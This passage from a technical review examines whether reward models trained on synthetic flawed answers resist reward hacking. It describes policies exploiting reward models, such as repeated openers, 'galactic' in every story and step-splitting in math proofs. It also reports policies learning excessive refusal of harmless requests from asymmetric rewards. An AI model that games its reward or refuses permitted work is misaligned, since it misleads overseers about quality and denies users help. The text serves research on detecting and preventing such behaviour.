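In Srivastava and colleagues' own figures, some kinds of tie scored lower than training without ties, although they write that every kind did better. On RewardBench, paraphrases and matched answers scored marginally lower. On reWordBench, the unrelated-question ties that CROME adopted scored about a point lower.

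The adopted ties raised Chat Hard by 7.7 points but made almost no difference to Chat, Safety or Reasoning. This suggests that ties under an unrelated question teach the reward model to take the question into account, which should help with the off-topic LLMBar answers in Chat Hard. They may do little about rewriting traces.

Paraphrases target the traces more directly, and they barely changed either average. That could mean the traces were small, or that the paraphrases had a different trace from the degraded answers. The benchmarks can't distinguish between these explanations. Most reWordBench transformations alter both answers in a pair in the same way, so a penalty for altered text cancels out.

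### Checking the pairs for traces

A developer can look for traces of the rewriting before starting a large training run. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating the bias in a preference dataset by pairing both responses with a prompt from another example. Any preference that remains must come from the responses alone.

A simple version of this check is to train a small classifier to identify the rejected response in a pair without access to the prompt, then test it on pairs from prompts that were not in its training data. For off-topic answers, its accuracy should ideally be close to 50%, because a good answer to another question has nothing wrong with it in isolation. Much higher accuracy would mean that something else distinguishes the rejected answers. In the pairs that Park and colleagues made, it could be GPT-4's style.

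For other defects, a high result is ambiguous because the classifier may be detecting the defect itself. It can detect a missing ending or a contradiction without the prompt, and a classifier built on a large language model may have learned that Curie did not win a prize in 1921. To resolve this, the developer can give the same classifier sound answers paired with harmless rewrites of them, and count how often it labels the rewrite as the rejected response. These pairs contain no defect, so a result above 50% suggests that the classifier is detecting traces of the rewriting. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so a result of 55% would be hard to attribute to chance.

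The developer can also use these rewrites to measure how much a finished reward model relies on the trace. The measure is the drop in score from a sound answer to its harmless rewrite, divided by the drop from the sound answer to the flawed version. In the linear example, this ratio is 50% for a trace of size 1 and 90% for a trace of size 3, even though ranking accuracy on the flawed pairs is the same. After training with neutral pairs, the ratio is about 2%.

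The harmless rewrites have to resemble the flawed ones in everything but the defect. A model asked to "paraphrase this text" may keep the structure, while a model asked to insert a subtle error may reorganise the whole answer in a way that hides the error. It is safer to reuse the prompt that produced the flawed responses and replace only the instruction that describes the error, for example with a request for a different but equally correct detail.

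## Does the training carry over to defects nobody wrote in?

A developer can list the defects written into the training pairs and test a reward model on each one. But a policy in training can produce defects that aren't on the list, so synthetic flawed responses are much more useful if they also teach the reward model to reject those.

The training plausibly carries over to defects nobody wrote in. A reward model that has learned to rank closely matched answers by their content should be harder to mislead with any surface feature, including ones the developer never thought of.

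The opposing argument is that a reward model learns only the contrasts it is shown. Suppose its score is a weighted sum of features of the response, w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ. The margin of a pair is then

w₁(f₁⁺ − f₁⁻) + w₂(f₂⁺ − f₂⁻) + … + wₖ(fₖ⁺ − fₖ⁻)

If the two responses differ only in the first feature, such as a wrong date, training on the pair changes only w₁. Only the ordinary pairs affect the weight on vagueness. Real reward models use the same parameters for many features, so some transfer is possible, but this argument gives no reason to expect much.

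Results from earlier sections are mixed. CROME improved on most of reWordBench's alterations, which weren't in its training data, while Park and colleagues' reward model got worse on three of the six biases they tested.

### Lessons from checking summaries

Researchers ran into this problem earlier, when they trained models to check summaries. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryscinski et al., 2019) introduced FactCC, a classifier that decides whether a sentence is consistent with a news article. To make training data, a program picks a random sentence from the article, paraphrases it by translating it into another language and back, and labels both versions consistent. It then negates them or swaps a name, number or pronoun, and labels the results inconsistent. Since both labels include paraphrases, a classifier can't use traces of paraphrasing to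 tell the labels apart.

The training carried over only partly. According to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022), FactCC's weighted accuracy was above 70%, about 20 points higher than a model trained on general data about which sentences follow from others. But it failed on highly abstractive summaries, which express the article's content in new words. Its training sentences came straight from the articles, so they included few examples of this kind. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) attributes the limit to the rules used to create the errors, which can't simulate every type of error.

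Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, compared such artificial errors with the ones summarisers make. The two kinds of error differed considerably on XSum, a dataset of one-sentence news summaries, and human labels of real errors made better training data. A summariser may add a plausible detail that the article never mentions. FactCC's rules can't imitate this, because they replace one name with another from the same article.

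More realistic artificial errors gave better results. MiniCheck (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) used GPT-4 to write examples that can only be judged by combining facts from several sentences. A checker with 770 million parameters, trained partly on these examples, was about as accurate as GPT-4 on human-labelled claims from language models.

OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024), a language model that writes critiques of code, is another encouraging case. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, and OpenAI used this code in training the critic. In tests on naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred its critiques to those of human reviewers 63% of the time. However, CriticGPT started from a model that could already find many bugs, so this figure doesn't show how much training on the inserted bugs helped.

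### Edits that teach only what they change

Counterfactually augmented data is closely related to synthetic flawed responses. People create it by editing a training example just enough to change its correct label. In one example from *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021), the premise is about a woman whose two children are eating pizza. The sentence "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from it. Changing "eating" to "drinking" makes the sentence contradict the premise.

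A classifier trained only on such examples could learn to use only the verb. The number of children is the same in the original and the edited sentence, but the labels differ, so the number no longer helps to predict the label. The classifier learns to ignore it, and then fails when someone changes "two children" to "three children". Joshi and He show in a linear model that this can make a classifier worse than one trained without edited examples.

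They then tested the idea on a real language model, RoBERTa. They sorted the edits by type and trained on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type, or on 1,400 ordinary examples. The columns show the type of edit in the test examples:

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
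| Word replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

Training on replaced words raised accuracy on replaced words by 4.5 points and lowered it on every other type of defect. Training on replaced phrases, the broadest category, transferred better.

Results were also better on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts, where only 683 of the 9,427 training examples were edits of the chosen type. Training on edits that replaced words improved accuracy on all five types tested, including a rise from 61.0% to 70.8% on changed numbers. The other, ordinary training examples may have kept the model from ignoring the parts of the text that the edits didn't change.

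The harm should be smaller for reward models. A reward model learns nothing from a preference pair about a feature that both responses share, but it doesn't learn to ignore that feature either. As long as the developer keeps the ordinary pairs, it can still learn about other defects from them.

The variety of edits mattered more than the number of examples. Joshi and He got better accuracy on a different dataset by including more types of edit while keeping the number of examples at 1,400. When they increased the number of examples instead, the edited data lost its advantage at around 2,000, and ordinary data did better beyond that. Huang, Liu and Bowman also found that edited data had no advantage over a similar amount of ordinary data (*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, 2020).

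When editing examples to create a contradiction, people often added a word such as "not", which strengthened an existing link between negation and contradiction in the data. On examples with a negation but no contradiction, accuracy was 55.7% after training on edited data and 63.3% after training on ordinary data.

### Matching errors that still didn't transfer

If artificial errors fail because they are unrealistic, copying a model's real errors more closely should help. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, using three small models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) that multiplied four-digit numbers and solved 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles step by step. Unlike reward models, these models generate solutions instead of scoring them, but the question of transfer is the same.

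Wu and colleagues first studied the mistakes that models make after training on correct solutions, then wrote a program to imitate them. In multiplication, for example, half of the errors it inserted into addition steps wrongly added or omitted a carry. In a fifth of the training solutions, the program chose one to four correct steps and replaced each with a wrong step, the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake", and the correct step. The models learned to produce the admission and the correction, but not the error.

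The program imitated the models' real errors very closely. For each model, Wu and colleagues took 100 multiplication solutions containing a real error and ran their program 10,000 times on the step where the error occurred. The program reproduced the exact error at least once in 95% of cases for Qwen2.5, 99% for Gemma 3 and 96% for Llama 3.2. In 70% of the Qwen cases, it produced the exact error with a probability above 15%.

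The models nevertheless became much better at recognising inserted errors than natural ones:

| Model and task | Inserted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

Models often failed to fix errors they had recognised. Qwen2.5 corrected 99% of inserted multiplication errors but only 40% of natural ones, and in a quarter of the failures it repeated the original mistake. Overall accuracy in multiplication rose by less than five points for every model. In Sudoku, it rose by about ten points for two models and not at all for Gemma 3.

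Wu and colleagues conclude that the context in which an error occurs is what matters. Their program damaged steps at random, so most of them were steps the model could do correctly. The model's own mistakes come in steps that are hard for it, where it mistakes the wrong result for the right one.

The same could easily happen with a reward model that starts from the same language model as the policy. Suppose that model has learned 90% of the facts that a set of answers depends on. Then 90% of randomly inserted errors concern facts it knows. If the policy misstates 2% of the facts it knows and 60% of those it doesn't, only 23% of its own errors concern known facts. A reward model that catches every error about a known fact and guesses on the rest would correctly rank 95% of the pairs with inserted errors, but only 62% of the pairs with the policy's own errors. Training on more inserted errors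 wouldn't close this gap.

Sudoku fits this explanation less well, because checking a move is much easier than finding one, yet recognition fell most there. The inserted Sudoku errors may have been less realistic, but Wu and colleagues measured realism only for multiplication.

They also tried asking language models to insert the errors. The models often wrote that they were making a mistake, or made implausible ones. A developer who generates flawed responses this way would need to check for both problems.

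### Vagueness after OffsetBias

The results for reward models are similar. Roughly a tenth of the 80,000 or so pairs in the Skywork collection come from OffsetBias, which Park and colleagues published in 2024. In 2025, Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models, all trained on this collection, and found that they still misjudged most of the vague and jargon-laden pairs.

Park and colleagues asked for answers with wrong facts, omissions, irrelevant material and departures from the instruction, but not for vague answers. They knew that technical terms could mislead model judges, but wrote no pairs specifically about them. When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained on at most 1,000 pairs aimed at vagueness, disagreement on vague answers fell by 22.7 points.

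A small number of pairs about vagueness seems to have reduced the reward models' preference for it, which thousands of pairs about other defects had not done. The evidence would be stronger if someone had trained the same models on Skywork without OffsetBias, because they might have preferred vagueness even more.

### Searching with the reward model's own scores

A developer can use a reward model's scores to look for the defects it will miss, instead of guessing what they are. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) do this in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* with REFORM, a method that searches for bad answers that score too high and good answers that score too low.

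To find a bad answer, they first train a policy on preference data with the labels reversed, so that it tends to write the kind of answer people reject. At each point in the response, they take the five most likely next tokens and choose the token t with the highest value of

r(x, y so far + t) + α log π(t | x, y so far)

The first term favours tokens that the reward model scores highly, the second keeps the text fluent, and α sets the balance between them. To find a good answer with a low score, they use a policy trained on the correct labels and choose the token with the lowest r − α log π.

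The method needs five reward-model scores per token, or 1,000 for a 200-token answer. The scores are only approximate, because the reward model learned from complete responses and here scores unfinished ones.

In one example, a user asks how to attack a financial institution's computers. REFORM's refusal is sensible but full of stray capitals, and the reward model gives it −1.21. The dataset's rejected answer, which describes ways to carry out the attack, scores 2.08.

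Pathmanathan and Huang search for such variants only for the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which are the pairs the reward model ranks most confidently. That is about 2,100 pairs from Anthropic's Helpful–Harmless dataset and 3,750 from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. REFORM keeps a variant only if it reverses the ranking, so every new pair starts with a negative margin.

Like other filters for difficulty, this one lets through wrong labels, for example when the reversed policy happens to write a good answer. Pathmanathan and Huang had Gemini assess whether the variants were still as good or bad as intended. They trained on the variants without further human labelling, but suggest adding it as an improvement.

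The REFORM paper compares its method with two others that produce variants without using the reward model's scores. One makes random changes, and the other asks a large language model to change named attributes of the answer. REFORM was better at finding good answers that the reward model scored too low. It had no clear advantage in finding bad answers that the model scored too high, the kind that matters for synthetic flawed responses. Considering ten tokens at each step instead of five found more of these bad answers but made the text less readable.

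Reward models differ in which failures they have. In a workshop version of their paper, Pathmanathan and Huang report that REFORM found failures involving switches between languages in a reward model based on Qwen2.5, but not in one based on Mistral. A fixed list of defects could easily omit a failure like this.

The new pairs have to supplement the original ones. On 512 ordinary BeaverTails test pairs, the original reward model was 68.8% accurate, and one retrained from scratch on both sets of pairs was 67.0% accurate. When Pathmanathan and Huang instead fine-tuned the original model on the new pairs alone, its accuracy fell to 51.5%, barely better than guessing.

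To test robustness, Pathmanathan and Huang used Llama 3 to make answers wordier, misspell harmful words, repeat them or put them in capitals. They then measured how much less often the reward model ranked the pair correctly. The conference version, *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2026), reports an average improvement of 35% to 45%, which presumably means that the drop in accuracy shrank by that share. For example, a reward model that had lost half of its correct rankings would lose about 30% of them after retraining. With capitals, however, the retrained model did slightly worse.

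These tests altered only the chosen answers, so they show that the reward model became better at recognising a good answer in an unfamiliar form, not that it learned to reject unfamiliar defects. Pathmanathan and Huang also do not compare REFORM with a reward model trained on the variants from the other two methods. Random changes to the same pairs might have improved robustness nearly as much.

They also used the retrained reward model to select answers and train policies on BeaverTails. The resulting answers were slightly less harmful than those obtained with the original reward model and about as readable. But the optimisation was mild, since best-of-N used only 16 candidates per prompt and reinforcement learning used early stopping.

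A search can also produce a written description of the defect, which makes it easier to write more pairs. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, a language model proposes response flaws that a reward model might favour, tests whether it does, and refines the most promising ideas over several rounds. Among other flaws, the search found that a strong open reward model favoured made-up details, unsupported quotes and unnecessary spaces. A developer might have guessed the first two, but few would have guessed the spaces.

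### Estimating transfer before relying on it

Transfer seems to depend most on how much the written defects overlap with the policy's own. A developer can estimate this by sampling flawed answers from the policy and sorting them by type. Given Wu and colleagues' result, matching the types isn't enough, and the errors also have to occur where the policy tends to go wrong. If the policy always dates Marie Curie's physics prize correctly, changing 1903 to 1905 does little to teach the reward model to catch the policy's real mistakes. It would be better to ask the policy the same question many times and insert errors where its answers disagree.

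Variety is the best protection against defects that the sample misses. To test whether a training set is varied enough, a developer can leave out one type of defect at a time and measure accuracy on it. If the reward model ranks vague answers almost as well without any vague examples in training, it will probably handle some other unfamiliar defects too. If accuracy drops to where it was before the developer added any flawed pairs, each new defect will need its own pairs.

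More variety in the training data doesn't help if the reward model can't detect the defect at all. One can test this by training it directly on some of the policy's natural errors and measuring its accuracy on others of the same type. If accuracy stays near 50%, inserted errors won't do better, and the reward model needs something to check the answer against, such as a reference answer or a source.

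Developers will still miss some rare defects. If a developer reads 200 flawed answers and finds none with a defect outside the types written into the training data, the true share of such answers could be as high as 1.5%. At that rate, 64 flawed candidates for a prompt would have a 62% chance of including at least one, and best-of-N would select that candidate if the reward model scored it highest.

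## Does the training hold when a policy is optimised against the reward model?

Most of the results so far come from fixed test pairs. During optimisation, the policy keeps producing new answers, so the reward model has to be accurate on the answers it scores highest, few of which appear in any test set.

### What a rare exploit does

Suppose a share p = 1% of a policy's answers contain an exploit that the reward model misses, and that these answers outscore every honest one. Best-of-N selects an exploit whenever at least one of the N candidates contains it, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, or 47% for N = 64. If training on flawed responses teaches the reward model to catch nine in ten of these answers, p falls to 0.1% and the probability falls to 6%. But even at this lower p, the probability is 63% for N = 1,000.

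| Answers with an undetected exploit | Random pairs that include one | Best-of-64 picks one | Best-of-1,000 picks one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 47% | almost always |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 6% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.6% | 10% |

The second column shows why a test set can miss the problem. A reward model that misranks every pair that includes an exploit loses only 2 points of accuracy in the first row and 0.2 points in the second.

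Training also makes the exploit more common, which the example leaves out. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained policies for clinical counselling and creative writing with reinforcement learning. Their policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the update favours those that score above the group's average. If one response contains an exploit and scores one point more than the other 15, which all score the same, it is 0.94 points above the average and the others are 0.06 below it. Each training step uses 512 responses, so an exploit found in 0.1% of responses would appear about 100 times in 200 steps even if it never became more common.

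Repeated wording spread during the optimisation runs. The share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. By the end of the creative writing run, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

A KL penalty limits how much optimisation increases the share of answers that use an exploit. Suppose the exploit appears in a fraction p of the starting policy's answers and scores Δ points more than honest answers, which all score the same. Maximising the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy multiplies the odds of the exploit by e^(Δ/β). The exploit then appears in over half of the answers once Δ exceeds β ln((1 − p)/p), which is 4.6β for p = 1% and 6.9β for p = 0.1%. With β = 0.05, these thresholds are 0.23 and 0.35 points. Making the exploit ten times rarer therefore gives little protection if training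 reaches this optimum, and lowering the exploit's score helps more.

### Does benchmark accuracy predict the outcome?

Fixed pairs could still be a useful guide if reward models that rank them well also tend to train better policies. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RewardBench 2*. They scored 113 reward models on a benchmark where the model usually has to pick the one correct response out of four, then used each model to select the best of 16 answers on seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, code and factual questions. The correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the selected answers was 0.87.

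The benchmark predicted reinforcement learning much less well. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy, an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, with PPO against 17 of the reward models. They measured the results on nine tasks, where the untrained policy averaged 54.1. Some of the reward models started from a Tülu model like the policy and others from Llama:

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
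|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Tülu and Skywork data | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tülu, Tülu and Skywork data | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tülu, Skywork data only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tülu, Tülu data only | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tülu, Tülu data only, trained for longer | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu, labels reversed on purpose | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues found that PPO works best when the reward model comes from the same family as the policy and was trained on prompts similar to those used in PPO. Among the nine reward models that met both conditions and weren't deliberately made bad, those with benchmark scores from 50 to 69 produced almost the same PPO results.

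The older RewardBench, which many studies of flawed responses use, was no better at predicting policy performance. Two of these nine reward models had RewardBench accuracies of 76.2% and 85.9%, yet the policies trained on them scored 60.7 and 60.4. That difference in accuracy is larger than the RewardBench gain from either CROME or Park and colleagues' pairs.

Malik and colleagues also reported results from the best checkpoint of each run. A careful developer would use that checkpoint, but its result doesn't show any decline after the peak. Two reward models with equal results in the last column could differ in how soon over-optimisation began, and robustness to exploits should matter most for that timing.

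When answers are tailored to individual users, reward model benchmarks predict downstream results weakly, even for best-of-N. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares benchmarks' rankings of reward models with the models' rankings on downstream results. Its own benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-N and 0.37 with PPO, and two other benchmarks reached at most 0.14.

### CROME under selection and training

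Better evidence comes from using a reward model trained on flawed responses to select answers or train a policy. Srivastava and colleagues did both with the pairwise version of CROME. For best-of-N, the language model Gemma 2 wrote N answers to each of 2,985 RewardBench prompts. The pairwise model compared the first two, kept the better one, compared it with the third, and so on. GPT-4 then judged CROME's choice against RRM's:

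| N | CROME's choice better | RRM's choice better | Tie | CROME's share, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.0% | 14.1% | 57.8% | 66% |
| 8 | 34.4% | 17.2% | 48.5% | 67% |
| 16 | 41.1% | 20.4% | 38.5% | 67% |
| 32 | 45.5% | 22.0% | 32.5% | 67% |

At every N, CROME wins about two thirds of the comparisons that aren't ties, so its advantage doesn't seem to increase with optimisation. Its lead grows from 14 to 23 points because ties become rarer. This is presumably because two models choosing from 32 answers seldom pick the same one. The comparison with the plain reward model shows the same pattern.

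These results can't reveal over-optimisation either, because they compare two reward models at the same N. CROME could still win two thirds of the time even if the answers selected from 32 candidates were worse than those selected from four.

A safety test does show what happens as N grows. Srivastava and colleagues took harmful prompts from WildGuardTest and measured how often the selected answer was harmful:

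| N | Plain model | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.8% | 32.5% | 32.2% |
| 8 | 38.5% | 38.2% | 36.4% |
| 32 | 42.1% | 41.7% | 39.4% |

Selecting from more candidate answers (a larger N) made the chosen answers more harmful under all three reward models. The rate of harmful answers rose by 7.2 percentage points with CROME and by more than 9 with the other two, so the increase was about a fifth smaller with CROME. Refusals of harmless requests also became slightly rarer as N grew, which suggests that all three models tend to favour answering over refusing.

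CROME selected correct solutions to GSM8K math problems more often than the other two models when choosing among up to 16 candidates. Accuracy stayed between about 85% and 89% throughout, so the gain was at most a few percentage points.

To train policies, Srivastava and colleagues used three rounds of DPO. In each round, the policy wrote four answers per prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair. They tested the policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a model judges each answer against a reference answer. The comparison included ODIN, a method that separates the reward for length from the reward for quality:

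| Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 52.4% | 77.7% | 3,572 |
| ODIN | 41.5% | 38.5% | 1,866 |
| RRM | 56.2% | 79.6% | 3,774 |
| CROME | 59.9% | 78.5% | 3,445 |

CROME has the best win rate after adjusting for length, but RRM is slightly ahead without the adjustment, so CROME's advantage depends on how well the adjustment works. The policy optimised against CROME writes answers only 4% shorter than the one optimised against the plain reward model, so CROME's better ranking of short correct answers on RewardBench did little to shorten them.

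Both experiments use model judges, which is a weakness because such judges have their own biases, as the work on invented citations and flattery showed. If an exploit scores highly with both the reward model and the judge, it counts as an improvement.

The optimisation was also mild. By the usual formula, best-of-N moves the policy by a KL divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N. Gao and colleagues use the square root of this as the distance in their scaling law. It is 1.6 for N = 32 and 3.2 for their largest N of 60,000. In DPO, the reward model chose among only four answers at a time. Neither experiment resembles a long reinforcement learning run, in which the policy can build on an exploit for hundreds of steps.

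### Reinforcement learning against retrained reward models

A few studies have run reinforcement learning against a reward model trained on deliberately collected bad answers. The most encouraging is by Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*. They train a second policy to write bad answers that the reward model likes. This adversarial policy earns a reward of

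r₁(x, y) − λ r₂(x, y)

where r₁ is the reward model under attack, r₂ is another reward model and λ is usually above 1. The formula applies only when r₁ rates the answer above the average ordinary answer, and otherwise the reward is lower. The search found that leading reward models gave high scores to answers without punctuation and to answers with random text in the middle.

Bukharin and colleagues used these answers as rejected responses and the original policy's better answers as chosen ones. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the ordinary data and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Reinforcement learning against the new reward models ran for three times as many steps without signs of over-optimisation. In one setting, they followed Gao and colleagues and used a separate 70-billion-parameter reward model as the measure of true quality.

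The label on each pair depends on the second reward model being right. In the synthetic setting, Bukharin and colleagues measured how disagreement between two reward models correlated with the gold score. The correlation was −0.05 for ordinary answers and −0.70 for answers from the adversarial policy, so large disagreement was a much better sign of low quality in the adversarial answers. They therefore kept only the answers with unusually large disagreement, which makes wrong labels less likely.

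Part of the success may come from how closely the negatives match the responses produced in the test. A policy trained to raise the reward model's score wrote them, and ordinary reinforcement learning trains a policy on a similar objective. Negatives made by inserting errors into good answers don't have this advantage.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, damage answers in simpler ways. They swap characters or words, replace tokens that the model's gradients point to, and insert unrelated sentences. They then add a penalty to the training loss:

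w · max(0, r(x, damaged y) − r(x, y))²

The penalty applies only while the damaged answer scores higher than the original, so the reward model is less likely to learn an exaggerated aversion to the damage. Tamber and colleagues report that combining such methods reduced reward hacking in reinforcement learning and produced better-aligned policies. Training against one kind of attack often failed to protect against others.

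They also found that a weak search can make a reward model look more robust than it is. Their attacks tried 256 variants per step for up to 512 steps, or up to about 131,000 variants of one answer. Best-of-32 is a far weaker search because it compares only 32 answers.

Baldo and colleagues obtained the least encouraging result. They trained a counselling reward model on psychologists' preferences and measured quality with an outside benchmark, MindEval. When they trained a policy on the reward model alone, the policy's reward score kept rising, but its MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. In a separate run, a language model read samples of the policy's responses during training and described 20 habits that the reward model seemed to encourage.

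They then built about 15,000 pairs to correct the reward model. Each pair had a chosen response that showed none of these habits and scored highly with the original reward model, and a rejected response that showed at least one. They added the pairs to the original 30,000 examples and retrained the reward model. Accuracy on the test set hardly changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. When they trained a policy against the new reward model, MindEval again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. The habits that the language model found with the new reward model were mostly different from the original 20.

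This is the closest test of whether correcting known defects prevents over-optimisation, and the correction didn't prevent it. But the rejected responses were the policy's own, so the experiment doesn't test deliberately inserted errors. The pairs may also have been too easy, because the chosen response had to have a high score, so the original reward model probably ranked many of them correctly already. Selecting by that score could also have favoured responses with other, unnoticed exploits.

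Some of the habits don't suit preference pairs. A single reply that opens with "Okay" does no harm, so it is doubtful that a pair should label it as worse. The problem is that most replies open this way, which a reward model can't detect when it scores one reply at a time. Baldo and colleagues also tried training on conversations of up to four replies, which gave the reward model the policy's earlier replies as input, but over-optimisation still occurred.

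Their preferred remedy penalises the habits and leaves the reward model unchanged. Every five steps, the language model looks for new habits, and a judge subtracts half a point for each listed habit in a response. They used this remedy in the run that produced the 20 habits, and the MindEval score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. The penalties also helped with the retrained reward model.

Results have been better on narrower tasks. Li and colleagues' retrained verifier gave few false rewards in repeated training runs, but it had reference answers to check against. Leng and colleagues' reward model improved a policy's calibration under PPO, although the policy mostly became less confident. Nobody has reported such a test for Master-RM, and RRM's test with a planted phrase used only best-of-N sampling.

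### When the policy learns the opposite fault

A reward model that penalises a defect too strongly can push a policy into the opposite defect, as may have happened with ODIN. The policy trained against ODIN gave answers about half as long as the policy trained against the plain reward model, and its win rate was 39 points lower before adjusting for length. It also did worse after the adjustment, so the shorter answers had probably lost useful content. Srivastava and colleagues don't report results for the untrained policy, so we can't tell how much the policy declined during training.

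Counting only the original defect can hide other changes in the policy's behaviour. For example, if the reward model penalises all citations, the policy may stop citing anything. The count of invented citations then falls to zero, and the training looks like a complete success.

Excessive refusal can arise in the same way. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer scores −4 and a refusal scores 0. If a policy has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is 5p − 4, so refusing scores better on average whenever p is below 80%. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies that refused harmless or ambiguous requests because of such asymmetric rewards.

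In *ScalePRM* (2025), policies exploited the reward in opposite ways depending on its design. The reward came from a verifier, trained on synthetic data, that judged the steps of mathematical solutions. When the reward included the share of correct steps, policies split simple operations into many tiny steps. When another design divided the reward by the number of steps, they put the whole solution into one step.

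A reward model that gives low scores too readily in general causes a similar problem. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) warns that such a model will underrate good policies, and training will then avoid them.

### The missing experiment

A decisive experiment would train several reward models on the same ordinary data, changing only the pairs added to it. One model would get 10,000 more ordinary pairs, another would get 10,000 pairs with deliberately inserted errors, and a third would get 10,000 pairs with the policy's own errors. A fourth could get harmless rewrites labelled as ties, to show how much of any effect comes from rewriting alone. Given what Malik and colleagues found, all of them should start from the same model family as the policy.

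In Malik and colleagues' factuality test, reward models were worse at rejecting wrong answers when the errors were natural than when a prompt had asked for them. But natural errors can be harder to collect. Bukharin and colleagues trained an ordinary policy well past its best point and used its answers as attacks. The attacks succeeded on only 8% of test prompts, compared with 100% for the adversarial policy.

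The experiment should compare the methods at equal cost as well as with equal numbers of pairs, because the price per pair can differ greatly. At the prices Srivastava and colleagues report, one dollar pays for about 5,000 rewritten answers. If a person charges a dollar to check a natural error, the same dollar pays for only one. CROME's comparison with RRM at a similar budget measured only ranking accuracy.

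Each reward model would then be used to train several policies with different random seeds, since chance affects which exploit a policy finds first. The runs should continue well past the peak in quality, and results should be reported for every checkpoint, not only the best. People, or a judge with access to reference answers, should measure quality. The model that wrote the errors shouldn't be the judge, because it may miss the same flaws as the reward models.

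At each checkpoint, the researchers would also count how often each written-in defect appears, along with several defects left out of the training data and the opposite of each defect. These counts need fairly large samples. A rise from 1% to 2% is less than two standard errors with 1,000 answers per checkpoint, but about 2.6 with 2,000, which would be hard to attribute to chance.

| Change during training | Likely explanation |
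|---|---|
| All defects stay rare and quality holds | The training carries over to other defects |
| Written-in defects stay rare but others spread | The policy has found exploits that the pairs didn't cover |
| Written-in defects spread as well | The reward model learned rewriting traces, or its penalty is too small |
| Written-in defects disappear but their opposites spread | The reward model has over-corrected |

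Baldo and colleagues' retraining result looks most like the second row, though with the policy's own errors in place of written-in ones.
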